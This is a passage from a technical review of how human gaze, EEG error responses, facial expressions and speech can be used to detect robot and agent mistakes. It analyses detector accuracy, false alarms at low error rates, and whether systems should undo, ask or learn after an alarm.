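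By a rough estimate from their figures, a failure made the robot's turn at least a third longer. A puzzle took 191 seconds on average, including about 16 seconds added by the failure. The other 175 seconds covered four turns by the robot and three by the person, so a normal robot turn averaged at most about 44 seconds, and probably less, since the person's turns also took time. Someone who kept shifting their gaze at the usual rate would therefore have made at least a third more shifts during a turn with a failure, so the increase in overall gaze shifts is weak evidence that the failures changed anyone's behaviour. *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (2025), which trained classifiers on data from the same experiment, used rates instead of counts.

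Recording length does not explain the other results as easily. Wrong placements lasted slightly longer than pauses, but only pauses came with detectably more shifts to the robot's body. The share of gaze on an area also does not automatically grow with time. Transition entropy tends to be underestimated in short recordings, because six areas allow 30 possible shifts and a short recording contains too few examples to show how varied a person's gaze is. This bias would make entropy higher for the failures, which had longer recordings, but their entropy was lower.

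But the lower gaze entropy may reflect the robot's movements rather than its error. During a wrong placement, the arm went down to the puzzle twice. A robot that correctly placed two pieces in one turn might make viewers look back and forth between gripper and puzzle in the same way. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed a correct action with the same movements and duration.

The pause is different because a robot can detect it without an observer. A simple timer that compares the time since the robot's last movement with the time the step normally takes will catch a 15-second delay every time. Gaze could still help the robot determine whether the person minds the delay.

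An observer could be especially helpful when the robot puts a piece in the wrong place, because the robot carries out its plan normally and its timers and motors register nothing unusual. The gaze evidence is thinner for these errors, however. It consists of the lower entropy, the uncorrected count of gaze shifts, and people's looks at the place where the piece should have gone.

### Looks at the correct place

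People often looked at the right place for a piece before the robot got there. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that robots could use these anticipatory looks to recover from failures. If a robot is heading for one spot while its partner keeps looking at another, the partner's gaze might indicate both that the robot has made a mistake and where the piece belongs.

Participants looked at the correct place an average of 3.42 times during a pause and 14.84 times during a wrong placement, counted from the start of each failure until the robot began to correct it. A difference in duration alone could explain this gap only if the wrong placement lasted about 65 seconds, which is longer than the robot's whole turn.

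The position of the arm is a more likely explanation. During a pause, the gripper stayed beside the robot's unused pieces and nothing was happening on the puzzle. During a wrong placement, the arm was over the puzzle, where the correct place was. The gap was much smaller in the share of puzzle-viewing time that people spent looking at the correct place, which was 35% during pauses and 41% during wrong placements. The average across all four puzzles was about 38%. People therefore seem to have looked at the correct place about as much as usual, rather than turning to it because the robot had made an error.

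A partner's looks at the correct place could still be useful to a robot that compares its own target with the partner's gaze, whether or not the error prompted them. But the looks became less frequent during the session.

| Puzzle | Share of puzzle-viewing time spent on the correct place | Gaze shifts to the correct place, per piece |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Rocket | 47% | 10.33 |
| 2. Rabbit | 44% | 10.65 |
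| 3. Turtle | 38% | 7.66 |
| 4. Cat | 22% | 5.47 |

Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people may have become less engaged. If so, much of the signal disappeared in less than 20 minutes, which would be a serious problem for a robot that someone works with every day. But everyone solved the puzzles in the same order, ending with the cat, so the drop may be due to that puzzle. People may have found it harder to tell in advance where its pieces went, or its shape may have drawn their eyes elsewhere. The researchers chose puzzles of similar difficulty, but they would have had to vary the order between participants to separate the effect of the puzzle from the effect of time. The type of failure doesn't explain the drop, because its order did vary.

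Observations of the coffee robot's customers are independent evidence that attention wanes. Of the returning customers, 43% became less engaged over repeated visits, for example by looking at their phones or walking away while the robot worked. Customers disengaged in similar ways in 46% of the interactions with more than one error. But people physically stepped in to help in 69% of those interactions, so repeated errors can also make people more involved.

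### The speed of gaze and of the brain's response

An observer's brain responds to a visible error in about a quarter of a second. A single eye movement can follow almost as quickly, but most of the gaze measures above need several seconds because they are based on many looks.

A failure should be easier to detect from several seconds of gaze than from one. Suppose 10% of a person's looks normally go to the robot's body and 30% do during a failure. At three looks per second, one second of gaze contains an average of 0.3 looks at the body normally and 0.9 during a failure, and often none in either case. Over five seconds, the averages are 1.5 and 4.5. If the looks are independent, the normal count typically varies by about 1.2 either way, which is less than the difference of 3 between the averages. This fits the virtual kitchen result, where predictions worked best with three to five seconds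 of data.

The false clicks were faster to detect because the software had the exact time of each click and had to distinguish between two well-defined patterns of eye movement. A robot's mistake may take ten seconds to unfold, and people may look at it at any point in that time.

The brain's response is faster, but its timing depends on where the person is looking. If the robot puts a piece in the wrong place while its partner is studying their own next piece, the partner's brain will not respond to the mistake until they look up. An eye tracker can show when they see the mistake, just as it can show when someone reads each word of a chatbot's reply.

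### Aligning EEG to fixations

Researchers can align the EEG to the start of a fixation instead of to an event on a screen. The average over many such fixations is a *fixation-related potential*, the counterpart of an ERP for someone who is free to look around. For the tangram robot, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The EEG amplifier and the eye tracker record a shared timing pulse, so that the software can put both recordings on one clock.
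2. The software finds each fixation and the area it fell on.
3. It cuts out the EEG from shortly before the start of each fixation to about a second after it.
4. It compares fixations on a wrongly placed piece with fixations on correctly placed ones.

When gaze and EEG are combined, gaze shows when the person looked and at what, and the EEG may show whether they registered an error. Gaze also helps identify what caused an error-like response. The robot is a more likely cause if the person had just looked at its piece than if they had just looked at their phone.

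The first difficulty is that eye movements interfere with recordings of brain responses. The front of the eye is electrically positive compared with the back, so every eye movement changes the voltage on the scalp, often by far more than the two microvolts that separated observed errors from correct actions in flanker tasks. Researchers have to remove this signal statistically. They also need to compare looks that followed eye movements of similar size and direction, or the software may learn to recognise the movement instead of the error.

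Overlap is another problem. The brain's response to what a person saw may last more than half a second, so the response to one look is often still under way when the next begins. Researchers therefore describe the whole recording as a sum of overlapping responses:

x(t) = Σ_k r_c(k)(t − t_k) + n(t).

Here t_k is the time when fixation *k* began, c(k) is its type (for example, on a wrongly or a correctly placed piece), r_c(k) is the brain's response to that type, and n(t) is noise. The software finds the responses that best fit the recording. This works because fixations differ in length. If each lasted exactly 300 milliseconds, the late part of one response would always coincide with the early part of the next, and no calculation could separate them.

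Some errors also happen without a fixation from which to measure the delay. When people follow a moving arm, their eyes glide along with it, and the arm may go wrong partway through. People can also see an error without moving their eyes, as van Schie's observers did. The software then has to measure the delay from the robot's movement, which it can do if the robot records exactly when and where its arm moved.

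## Turning gaze and brain signals into an error detector

An error detector is software that estimates from a stretch of recording whether the agent has just made a mistake. Engineers build one in much the same way for EEG, gaze and facial expressions. They cut the recordings into windows, reduce each window to numbers called *features*, and train the software on windows labelled as errors or correct actions. They then set a threshold for the alarm and test the detector on people whose recordings were not used in training.

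Reported accuracy depends heavily on the test. It is usually higher when researchers give the software the time of each possible error than when the software has to search for errors. It can also be misleadingly high because one answer is far more common than the other.

### From recording to alarm

In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, the researchers followed a typical procedure for EEG:

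1. They subtracted the average of all electrodes from each electrode, which removes disturbances that affect the whole scalp.
2. They filtered out activity faster than 10 cycles per second and kept 60 samples per second.
3. They cut out the stretch from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the feedback that revealed an error or a success.
4. They averaged the voltage over short, overlapping windows to reduce the number of features.
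5. They trained a classifier to tell errors from correct trials.

Their classifier, *linear discriminant analysis*, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of features from one trial, the score is w·x, where

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_error − μ_correct).

The two μ terms are the average feature values for error trials and correct trials, and Σ describes how the features vary together from trial to trial. A feature gets a large weight if it differs clearly between error and correct trials but otherwise varies little. The formula can also use one electrode's signal to cancel noise in another's.

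Σ is hard to estimate. Gherman and Zander's experiment on false statements used 768 features, which gives Σ 295,296 different values, but had only about 120 examples per person. *Shrinkage* pulls the estimate towards a simpler one in which the features vary independently, so that chance patterns in the training data have less influence.

Gaze windows last several seconds, and their features include the rate of gaze shifts, the share of gaze on each area and the transition entropy.

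The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a false alarm costs C_f and a missed error costs C_m, an alarm is worth raising when

P(error | recording) > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an error exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

However, a classifier's score is often not the probability used in this rule. Because errors are scarce, engineers commonly rebalance the training data so that errors and correct actions count equally. A score of 0.9 then means 9 to 1 odds of an error only if half of all actions are wrong. If 1% are wrong, multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

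### Single EEG trials

The 2-microvolt gap that de Bruijn and von Rhein found for observed errors is small compared with the noise in one trial, which is typically 10 microvolts. A detector that used a single voltage, with a threshold halfway between the two averages, would be right about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 repetitions of the same event would raise this to 84%.

A real detector has only one trial, but it can combine measurements from many electrodes and moments. A hundred measurements with independent noise would help as much as a hundred repetitions of the trial. But neighbouring electrodes and successive moments share much of their noise, so the gain is smaller.

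*ERP-XTTN* (Wyman and Hirshfield, 2026) tested how well this works under conditions close to those of a practical device, with three electrodes, filters that used only past data, and no calibration for the person being tested. It compared five decoding methods, each trained on everyone except one person and tested on that person. The last column below gives the sensitivity implied by the best AUC in each row, assuming that the scores for the two kinds of trial follow bell curves of equal width.

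| What the software had to recognise | People | AUC across the five methods | Sensitivity at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors in one cursor task | 11 | 0.83–0.86 | 59% |
| Errors in another cursor task | 6 | 0.73–0.79 | 45% |
| The person's own wrong responses | 40 | 0.79–0.87 | 62% |
| Words unrelated to the preceding word (N400) | 40 | 0.57–0.59 | 16% |

Results varied much less between methods than between tasks. A better algorithm may therefore improve detection less than a task that evokes a clearer response or a device with more electrodes. All five methods improved when Wyman and Hirshfield used every available electrode. Each decision took less than three milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so computing time is not an obstacle.

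The N400 result is discouraging for detecting errors in AI-generated text, because an unrelated word is a much more obvious anomaly than most false statements. Performance also varied widely between people. The AUC for error responses had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a detector that performs respectably on average can be nearly useless for some users.

Wyman and Hirshfield also averaged the trials that their method had wrongly flagged as errors. The average looked like a smaller version of the response to real errors. Some of these false alarms may have been reactions to something surprising. But a method that searches for a certain shape will also pick out random noise with that shape, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that people reacted.

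### Calibration and transfer between people

A detector trained on the user's own brain responses usually works better than one trained on other people's. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* compared personal classifiers with ones trained on other people's responses and generic ones built from simulated EEG. The personal classifiers did best wherever the researchers could train them, and the other two types performed similarly to each other. In one dataset, the researchers could not train a personal classifier because only 5% of the trials contained errors.

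Any reliable agent would make too few errors to calibrate a detector quickly. In *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, each participant completed 72 calibration trials, 22 of which contained a deliberate error. An agent that errs once in a hundred actions would need about 2,200 actions to make 22 errors, or almost 37 hours at one action a minute. Engineers can stage errors instead, but people may react differently to staged errors than to natural ones.

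Data from another task may not help much either. In *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) reviewed the waveforms reported for different kinds of error. They found that the peaks and delays varied even between similar tasks, and they could not identify one characteristic waveform for each kind.

Detecting errors is difficult even when the task stays the same and only the session changes. *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* tests software on one session of a cursor experiment after training it on another. The best method recognised 62% to 63% of errors and 80% to 82% of correct movements, for an overall accuracy of 76% to 78%. Judging from these figures, about 21% of the movements were errors, so software that called every movement correct would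 have been about 79% accurate while detecting no errors.

### Known onset and continuous monitoring

In most of these tests, the researchers gave the software the exact moment to examine. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), for example, used two-second windows of EEG from 12 observers, each cut around a known robot action. The software only had to classify the action in each window.

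A continuous detector has far more chances to be wrong. *Error-Related Negativity-Based Robot-Assisted Stroke Rehabilitation System* used a half-second window that moved forward in steps of 20 milliseconds, which amounts to 180,000 decisions an hour. If the software wrongly flagged one window in a thousand, it would make 180 false flags an hour. Many would belong to the same false alarm because successive windows overlap almost completely, but the user could still be interrupted every few minutes.

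The most useful features can also depend on whether the software is given the time at which an error began. *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback* studied a game in which a cursor sometimes moved in the wrong direction or hit an obstacle. When the software was given this time, it detected the wrong movements with about 65% accuracy and the collisions with about 75%. When it wasn't, the strength of different brain rhythms worked much better than voltages at fixed delays, which is unsurprising because the software had no moment from which to measure the delay.

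Continuous detection can still work in a controlled task. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, participants steered a robot while software searched their EEG for error responses. With a separate threshold for each person, the software had an average sensitivity of 70.0% and a false-alarm rate of 13.2%.

An agent's own records can narrow the search for a brain response to an error. In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), a robot announced a direction and then pointed, sometimes the wrong way. It recorded when it started moving and when its fingers formed the pointing gesture. The software took windows of brain signal forwards from the first marker and backwards from the second, so it searched only the period in which the mismatch could become visible. This works for actions with a clear beginning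 and end, but not for errors of omission.

### Detecting the tangram robot's failures from gaze

In *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal used gaze recordings from 26 participants in the tangram experiment. Each participant's data covered 12 correct turns by the robot, two pauses and two wrong placements. They trained separate models to distinguish each type of failure from correct turns, using data from 25 people and testing on the remaining one.

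The researchers first told the software when each failure began and let it use only the first few seconds that followed. Accuracy levelled off after about five seconds. They then withheld the start times and moved windows of 3, 5 or 10 seconds through the recordings, one second at a time. The accuracies in the last column are for the *random forest*, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

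| Failure | Accuracy, known onset | Failures caught, known onset | Accuracy of always answering "no failure" | Accuracy, sliding window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pause | 90% | 94% | 86% | About 60% |
| Wrong placement | 80% | 90% | 86% | About 60% |

The fourth column follows from the numbers of turns, since 12 of every 14 were correct. The detector for pauses was only slightly more accurate than a program that never raised an alarm, and the detector for wrong placements was less accurate. But the detectors caught at least nine in ten failures, and such a program would catch none. The number of false alarms they raised matters more, but the researchers reported only accuracy and the share of failures caught.

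Working out the false-alarm rate requires assuming a ratio of failures to correct turns in the test data. The researchers corrected the imbalance between the two with *SMOTE*, which creates artificial failures by moving the features of a real failure part of the way towards those of a similar one. They do not say whether they did this only to the training data. If the test data kept their original proportions, the detector raised false alarms on about 11% of correct turns for pauses and 22% for wrong placements. If the test data were balanced, the figures are 14% and 30%, and always answering "no failure" would score only 50%.

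If the researchers created the artificial failures before setting one person aside for testing, some of the training examples would be blends that included that person's own failures. The test would then overestimate how well the detector works on people it has not seen.

Another problem is that, in the test with known onset, the researchers shortened the recordings of failures but kept those of correct turns whole. Short recordings tend to give lower estimates of transition entropy, and failures had lower transition entropy in this experiment. The software could therefore have recognised some failures partly because their recordings were shorter.

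The sliding-window test avoids that problem because every window has the same length. But the researchers had trained the models on whole turns, and a few seconds of a normal turn can differ considerably from the turn's average. For instance, while the robot picks up a piece, its partner may look only at the gripper. Training on short windows might narrow the gap.

Without such training, an accuracy of 60% is poor. Two failures of about 15 seconds take little time compared with 12 normal turns, so a detector that never raised an alarm would probably be more than 90% accurate on the original recordings. If the researchers had balanced the windows, 60% would be a little better than guessing. Another method, a *support vector machine*, caught the most failures but was less than 50% accurate, presumably because it flagged so many normal windows.

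The timing results are more encouraging. The models performed best on gaze data from roughly three to eight seconds after a pause began, and from one to six seconds after the arm started moving toward the wrong place. In their best five-second windows, they detected pauses for about 70% of participants and wrong placements for up to about 60%. A robot that had already flagged a move as doubtful could check its partner's gaze during that period instead of monitoring it continuously.

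### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions and 1% of them are wrong. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% catches 9 of the 10 errors but also flags 99 of the 990 correct actions. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, point to actual errors.

These assumptions are generous. With the sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the robot-steering experiment, the detector would raise 7 true alarms and about 131 false ones, so only 5% of the alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a sensitivity of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

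This problem is easy to miss in laboratory experiments because they require many errors. In the experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list, the error rate was mostly between 5% and 55%, and in one it was 80%. If 20% of actions were wrong, the detector in the first example would produce 180 true alarms and 80 false ones. Because 69% of its alarms would be correct, it would seem useful in the laboratory, even though its false alarms would exasperate someone watching a reliable agent.

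### Combining signals and observers

Requiring two signals to agree before flagging an error can greatly reduce false alarms. If gaze and EEG each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their mistakes are independent, this rule flags 81% of errors and only 1% of correct actions. The table compares it with some other rules on the same 1,000 actions.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
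|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One signal | 9.0 | 99.0 | 8% |
| Either of two independent signals | 9.9 | 188.1 | 5% |
| Both of two independent signals | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Both of two signals with correlation 0.5 | 8.6 | 54.5 | 14% |
| At least two of three independent signals | 9.7 | 27.7 | 26% |
| All three independent signals | 7.3 | 1.0 | 88% |

The fourth row shows how fragile the benefit is. If each signal has a false-alarm rate *f* and the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, the chance that both flag the same correct action is

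f² + ρf(1 − f).

When ρ is zero, this is 1% in the example. When ρ is 0.5, it is 5.5%, so most of the improvement disappears.

Gaze and EEG from the same person are unlikely to be independent. A taxi passenger surprised by a sensible detour may look around and also show an error-like brain response. If the passenger is asleep, neither signal will reveal an error. Eye movements also disturb the EEG directly, so a detector that combines the two may partly measure the same signal twice.

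Several observers can help with some of this. If four people see the same event and respond after the same delay, averaging their EEG halves the noise. For a detector with an AUC of 0.85 and the same bell-curve assumption as before, sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 1% would rise from 19% to 73%. One observer may also notice something another misses.

But observers can also be wrong for the same reasons. An unexpected correct action can surprise all of them, and none of them notice a hidden mistake. People in a group also react to each other. At the coffee robot, one customer's reaction could set off the others', and groups spoke about 69 sentences per visit, compared with 3 for people on their own. Three friends laughing together may therefore be little more evidence of an error than one person laughing.

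### Detectors based on faces and speech

Facial expressions are another signal, and a camera is easier to use than an EEG cap. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, trained a detector on the faces of people watching a robot unpack boxes of pasta and drop one. Software measured the intensity of 17 facial movements, such as raising the brows, three times a second. A small neural network classified each moment as a reaction or not, and the system raised an alarm when enough moments within 3.67 seconds were classified as reactions.

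The researchers tested the detector on 19 people, leaving each out of the training in turn. It missed no errors but raised an average of 0.61 false alarms per trial. They then tried it on five new people who watched the robot sort pipes and joints and make mostly different mistakes. It missed 27% of the errors and raised 0.40 false alarms per trial. The average delay, weighted toward long delays, grew from 3.3 to 6.0 seconds. The detector transferred fairly well to the new task, but every trial contained an error, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform during long periods of correct work.

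The 19 people also don't include four others whose reactions didn't suit the method. Two showed no visible reaction to the dropped box, although they had noticed it, and the detector missed both errors. The other two kept reacting to the robot's normal movements, and the detector raised two false alarms for each.

All the false alarms that Stiber and colleagues examined came from reactions to something else the robot had done, such as placing an object correctly. Some people looked relieved when it succeeded after an earlier mistake. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) also found reactions to both successes and failures among 41 people who used a robotic trolley to find medical supplies in a laboratory or hospital. People associated failures with confusion, annoyance and frustration, but often reported surprise and relief after successes. Over repeated failures, confusion decreased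 and frustration increased, so a detector trained on first reactions may not recognise later ones.

The bench-building robot from 2025 used a facial detector and speech to detect errors. Stiber and colleagues report that it detected every error in the assembly and packing tasks, but implicit reactions accounted for only 38.5% of the detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing. People reported the other errors aloud. The comparison robot, which relied only on spoken reports, detected every error in assembly and 91.7% in packing.

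These percentages do not measure how many errors the implicit component could catch on its own, because when someone spoke up first, the system no longer needed to detect the error from their face. The perfect score also does not account for errors that people overlooked, since the researchers counted only errors that participants said they had observed.

Stiber and colleagues also do not report how often the robot raised a false alarm by asking its question about the task when nothing was wrong. Some participants took the questions as a sign that the robot was aware of its own uncertainty. Participants liked being asked, but they might like it less after a month of unnecessary questions.

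### Public tests on unseen people

In the ERR@HRI challenges, different teams tested their detectors on the same recordings of people whose data had not been used for training. The results were less encouraging than those of most individual experiments.

The first challenge, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), provided data from 23 employees who talked with a robotic well-being coach at work. Robot mistakes, such as interrupting or failing to answer, took up 17% of the test time. The organisers' own software was 71% accurate, while always answering "no mistake" would have been 83% accurate. The software's balanced accuracy was 54%, and the organisers described their results as "slightly above chance level".

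The second challenge used conversations between 42 people and a social robot or voice assistant. The two tasks were to detect the system's errors and to detect when people interrupted the robot to correct it. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) tested their software both on windows cut in advance and in a simulation of continuous use.

| Task | Windows with an event | Accuracy on windows | Events detected in continuous use | False alarms |
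|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System errors | 11.35% | 83% | 39.5% | 163 |
| Corrective interruptions | 3.33% | 97% | 29.0% | 97 |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because about 97% of the windows contained no interruption. The continuous results are more informative. Together with the organisers' combined scores, they imply that the software detected about 9 of 31 interruptions, so about 9 of its 106 alarms were correct. For system errors, the figure was about 34 of 197. The organisers also adjusted the thresholds after seeing the test results, which probably made these figures somewhat better than they would be on new data. Two teams beat the organisers' software on each task.

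The third challenge, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used webcam recordings of 45 people watching videos at home. Most of the videos showed a robot or a person failing at something, and these accounted for 87% of the recordings. The organisers' software had a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, about the same as guessing, because it labelled nearly every recording "failure". A second task used the faces of 29 people who saw only the start of an action and predicted whether it would end badly. The software identified their predictions with an AUC of 0.56. All three teams that submitted valid models beat the organisers' software on at least one task.

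A recording in the first task counted as a failure whenever the video contained one, even if the viewer's face never moved. This makes the test harsh, because the detector's score drops whether the viewer doesn't notice the failure, notices but shows no reaction, or reacts in a way the detector can't decode. The same would be true in practical use.

### Reactions outside the laboratory

Stiber and colleagues recorded 49 customers of the coffee robot in a public place over 39 visits, for a total of 211 minutes. Two people, rather than a detector, coded the reactions from video and sound, so the finding that 42 of 43 errors drew a reaction is an upper limit on what software could have detected from those reactions.

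Some reactions occurred mostly or only at errors. Customers looked shocked at 23% of errors, but did so at other times in only 3% of visits. They froze at 14% of errors and physically helped the robot at 44%, and the coders saw neither behaviour at other times. Helping is hardly an implicit signal, but a robot could use it to detect an error without anyone having to report it.

Other conditions would make detection harder. Customers used their phones in 38% of visits and filmed the robot in 44%, and a phone can block a camera's view of the face. Some customers also mistook deliberate actions for errors, so a detector could raise a false alarm even if it recognized their reactions perfectly. For example, the robot took two cups at a time so that the coffee wouldn't burn anyone's hand, and it gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them.

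Customers also took almost 19 seconds on average to react, by which time the robot could already be on a later step, and software could link the reaction to the wrong action. An initial reaction lasted 9.5 seconds on average, long enough to overlap with more than one movement. The bench-building robot's rule, which ignored reactions more than three seconds after the arm had last moved, would not show which of several movements had caused the reaction.

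A detector that misses an error at first might still catch it later if the error has further consequences. The robot did not immediately recover from 22 of its errors, and 14 of those drew more reactions as it carried on. In nine of the 14, the later reactions were more explicit. When the robot dropped a coffee capsule, one customer first said "Oh no" and later explained that the robot couldn't brew coffee without one. The explanation made the cause much clearer, but the robot was already making a cup of hot water by then.

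## What a system can do with the signal: undo, ask or learn

When the detector signals an error, the system can reverse the agent's last action, ask the user about it, or change how the agent behaves in future. False alarms matter much more for some of these uses than for others, so a detector that is too unreliable for one may be good enough for another.

### Undoing the action

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues let people correct the robot Baxter using only their brain responses. Each person sat half a metre from Baxter, between two targets, and a light showed which target was correct. Baxter moved its arm sideways towards one of them. A switch under the arm recorded when the arm left the table, and software checked the next 800 milliseconds of EEG for an ErrP. If it found one, Baxter switched to the other target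 and the face on its screen looked embarrassed. Otherwise, Baxter reached for its original target.

The software needed only 50 trials of training data from each person and reached each decision within 30 milliseconds, but many of its decisions were wrong. The analysis covers four people because the researchers left out a fifth, who had been meditating. When they retrained the software afterwards on whole sessions, it did better than in real time but still classified only 64% of trials correctly. They had programmed Baxter to choose the right target first in 70% of trials, so it would have ended at the right target less often by following those classifications than by ignoring the person.

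Seven other people watched Baxter without controlling it. The software's accuracy on their recordings was almost the same, at 65%, but Baxter chose correctly only half the time in nearly all of these sessions, so a similar detector would have improved the robot's results.

### When undoing does more good than harm

Let *p* be the base rate of errors, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. Suppose that the agent has two options, as Baxter did, so that reversing a wrong action makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong. Undoing every flagged action then fixes a share *p* × *s* of all actions and spoils a share (1 − *p*) × *f*. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, automatic undo helps only when

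p × s > (1 − p) × f,

which is the same as p > f / (s + f).

Adding (1 − p)(1 − f) to both sides of the first inequality gives

p × s + (1 − p)(1 − f) > 1 − p.

The left side is now the detector's accuracy, and the right side is the agent's success rate. So the detector has to be more accurate than a program that always answers "no error". Several detectors in the previous section failed that test, including the one for the robotic well-being coach.

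Paul Weger and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, November 2026) tested automatic undo with electrodes inside the brain. *When a brain interface should undo a command*, in the newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), describes the experiment. Ten patients who already had electrodes implanted for epilepsy monitoring controlled a racing game by making grasping movements. The car sometimes changed lanes when they had not meant it to. A second decoder examined the first second of brain activity after each lane change. Two of the patients played with the correction switched on, so the car returned to its old lane whenever this decoder detected an error.

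For those two, the detector caught about 75% of the unwanted lane changes and flagged about 5% of the intended ones. Their combined game results improved, although one benefited more than the other. The game also suited the method because players had three or four seconds to avoid an obstacle, so a correction that came a second late was still useful.

Implanted electrodes probably account for much of the detector's quality. *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, a preprint that appears to report the same research, traces the error response to fast activity that begins in the anterior insula and spreads to the prefrontal cortex. Scalp electrodes record fast activity from a region that deep poorly. The errors were also misreadings of the player's intention, so the player knew at once what should have happened.

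Even this detector would do more harm than good if the agent were reliable. *BCI, Decoded* applied the two rates to 10,000 actions by a hypothetical interface that is wrong 10% or 1% of the time. The middle row of the table below shows the break-even point.

| Wrong actions without undo | Errors fixed | Correct actions spoiled | Wrong actions with undo |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 750 | 450 | 700 |
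| 625 | 469 | 469 | 625 |
| 100 | 75 | 495 | 520 |

If an interface were wrong in 1% of its actions, the correction would raise its error rate to 5%. With a scalp-EEG detector like the one in the robot-steering experiment, correction reduces errors only when the agent is wrong more than about 16% of the time, and few people would keep using an agent that made that many mistakes.

A detector can be worth using at a lower base rate when errors do more harm than unnecessary corrections. If an error does 20 times as much harm as a spoiled action, the detector in the table is worth using even at a base rate of 1%, because the 75 errors it fixes count for as much as 1,500 spoiled actions. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues set their threshold to favour catching errors because a robot's mistake could injure someone.

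With more than two options, undo is worth less than the rule implies, because it removes a wrong action without supplying the right one. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (Henderson, Willett and colleagues, 2025) describes brain activity that could be used to detect errors made by an implant that turns attempted speech into text, with up to 86% accuracy. If the implant deleted a word each time an error was detected, the user would have to say the word again, even when it had been decoded correctly.

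Undo also has a deadline, which depends on the action. Software can return a car to its lane in a game, but it cannot unsend a message someone has read, and the coffee robot could not undo a spill. A brain response that arrives within a second is therefore soon enough to undo only some errors.

One way to limit the harm is to let the user reverse a mistaken correction. When Baxter wrongly changed targets, or failed to change when it should have, people's brains produced a second ErrP, about twice as large as the first and more consistent between people, perhaps because they expected the robot to obey them. In recordings where Baxter's first choice had been right, software recognised this second response with 87% accuracy. The researchers analysed it only after the experiment, so it was never used to steer the robot. A robot that used it would have to wait for this second reaction before completing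 its reach.

A milder correction would also do less damage when it is mistaken. In *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018) proposed fully reversing an implant's errors, because correcting them manually slows people down and frustrates them. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) instead proposed damping a cursor's errors, using brain activity from before the error. Briefly slowing a cursor does little harm if it was heading the right way.

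### Asking the user

A false alarm does even less harm if the system asks the user a question. If the user answers yes to "Is this the cup you wanted?", the action stands, whereas undoing a correct action creates an error. The bench-building robot asked questions in this way.

The gain is easy to calculate if the user always answers correctly. Let *c* be the cost of one question as a fraction of the cost of an uncorrected error. The system asks after every alarm, whether true or false, and fixes an error after every true one. Asking therefore helps when

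c < (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

The right side is P(error | alarm), the share of alarms that are correct. With the racing-game detector and an agent that errs 1% of the time, it is 75 out of 570, or about 13%. Suppose that a question costs a tenth as much as an error:

| Response to an alarm | Wrong actions left, per 10,000 | Questions asked | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignore it | 100 | 0 | 100 |
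| Undo the action | 520 | 0 | 520 |
| Ask the user | 25 | 570 | 82 |

When the system asks the user, the same signal makes the agent slightly better instead of five times worse. The improvement is small because 495 of the 570 questions are about correct actions. A user who has answered "yes" six times for every "no" may also start answering without looking, and then the calculation no longer holds.

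Unlike undoing an action, asking the person about it can improve the detector, because each answer labels a stretch of the recording as a response to an error or to a correct action. In a medical example described in *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania connected 13 hospital patients' EEG monitors to an AI system that messaged them on their phones. Patients responded to more than 67% of the seizures the system detected, and their feedback cut its false alarms by about 80%. If the agent's detector had the same reduction in false alarms and still caught as many errors, about 43% of its alarms would be correct instead of 13%.

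Those patients had a strong interest in accurate alarms and were in hospital for only a few days, so users of a household robot might answer less often. The labels would also be one-sided, because a system that asks only after an alarm learns which alarms were false but not which errors it missed. To find missed errors, it would also have to ask about some unflagged actions, perhaps chosen at random, which would mean more questions for the user.

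### Learning from brain responses

Undoing an action fixes one mistake, but the agent may repeat it. Researchers have therefore tried to use ErrPs as a reward in *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Someone normally has to specify what earns a reward, but Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues note that an ErrP can be available even when the right behaviour is hard to define or depends on the person.

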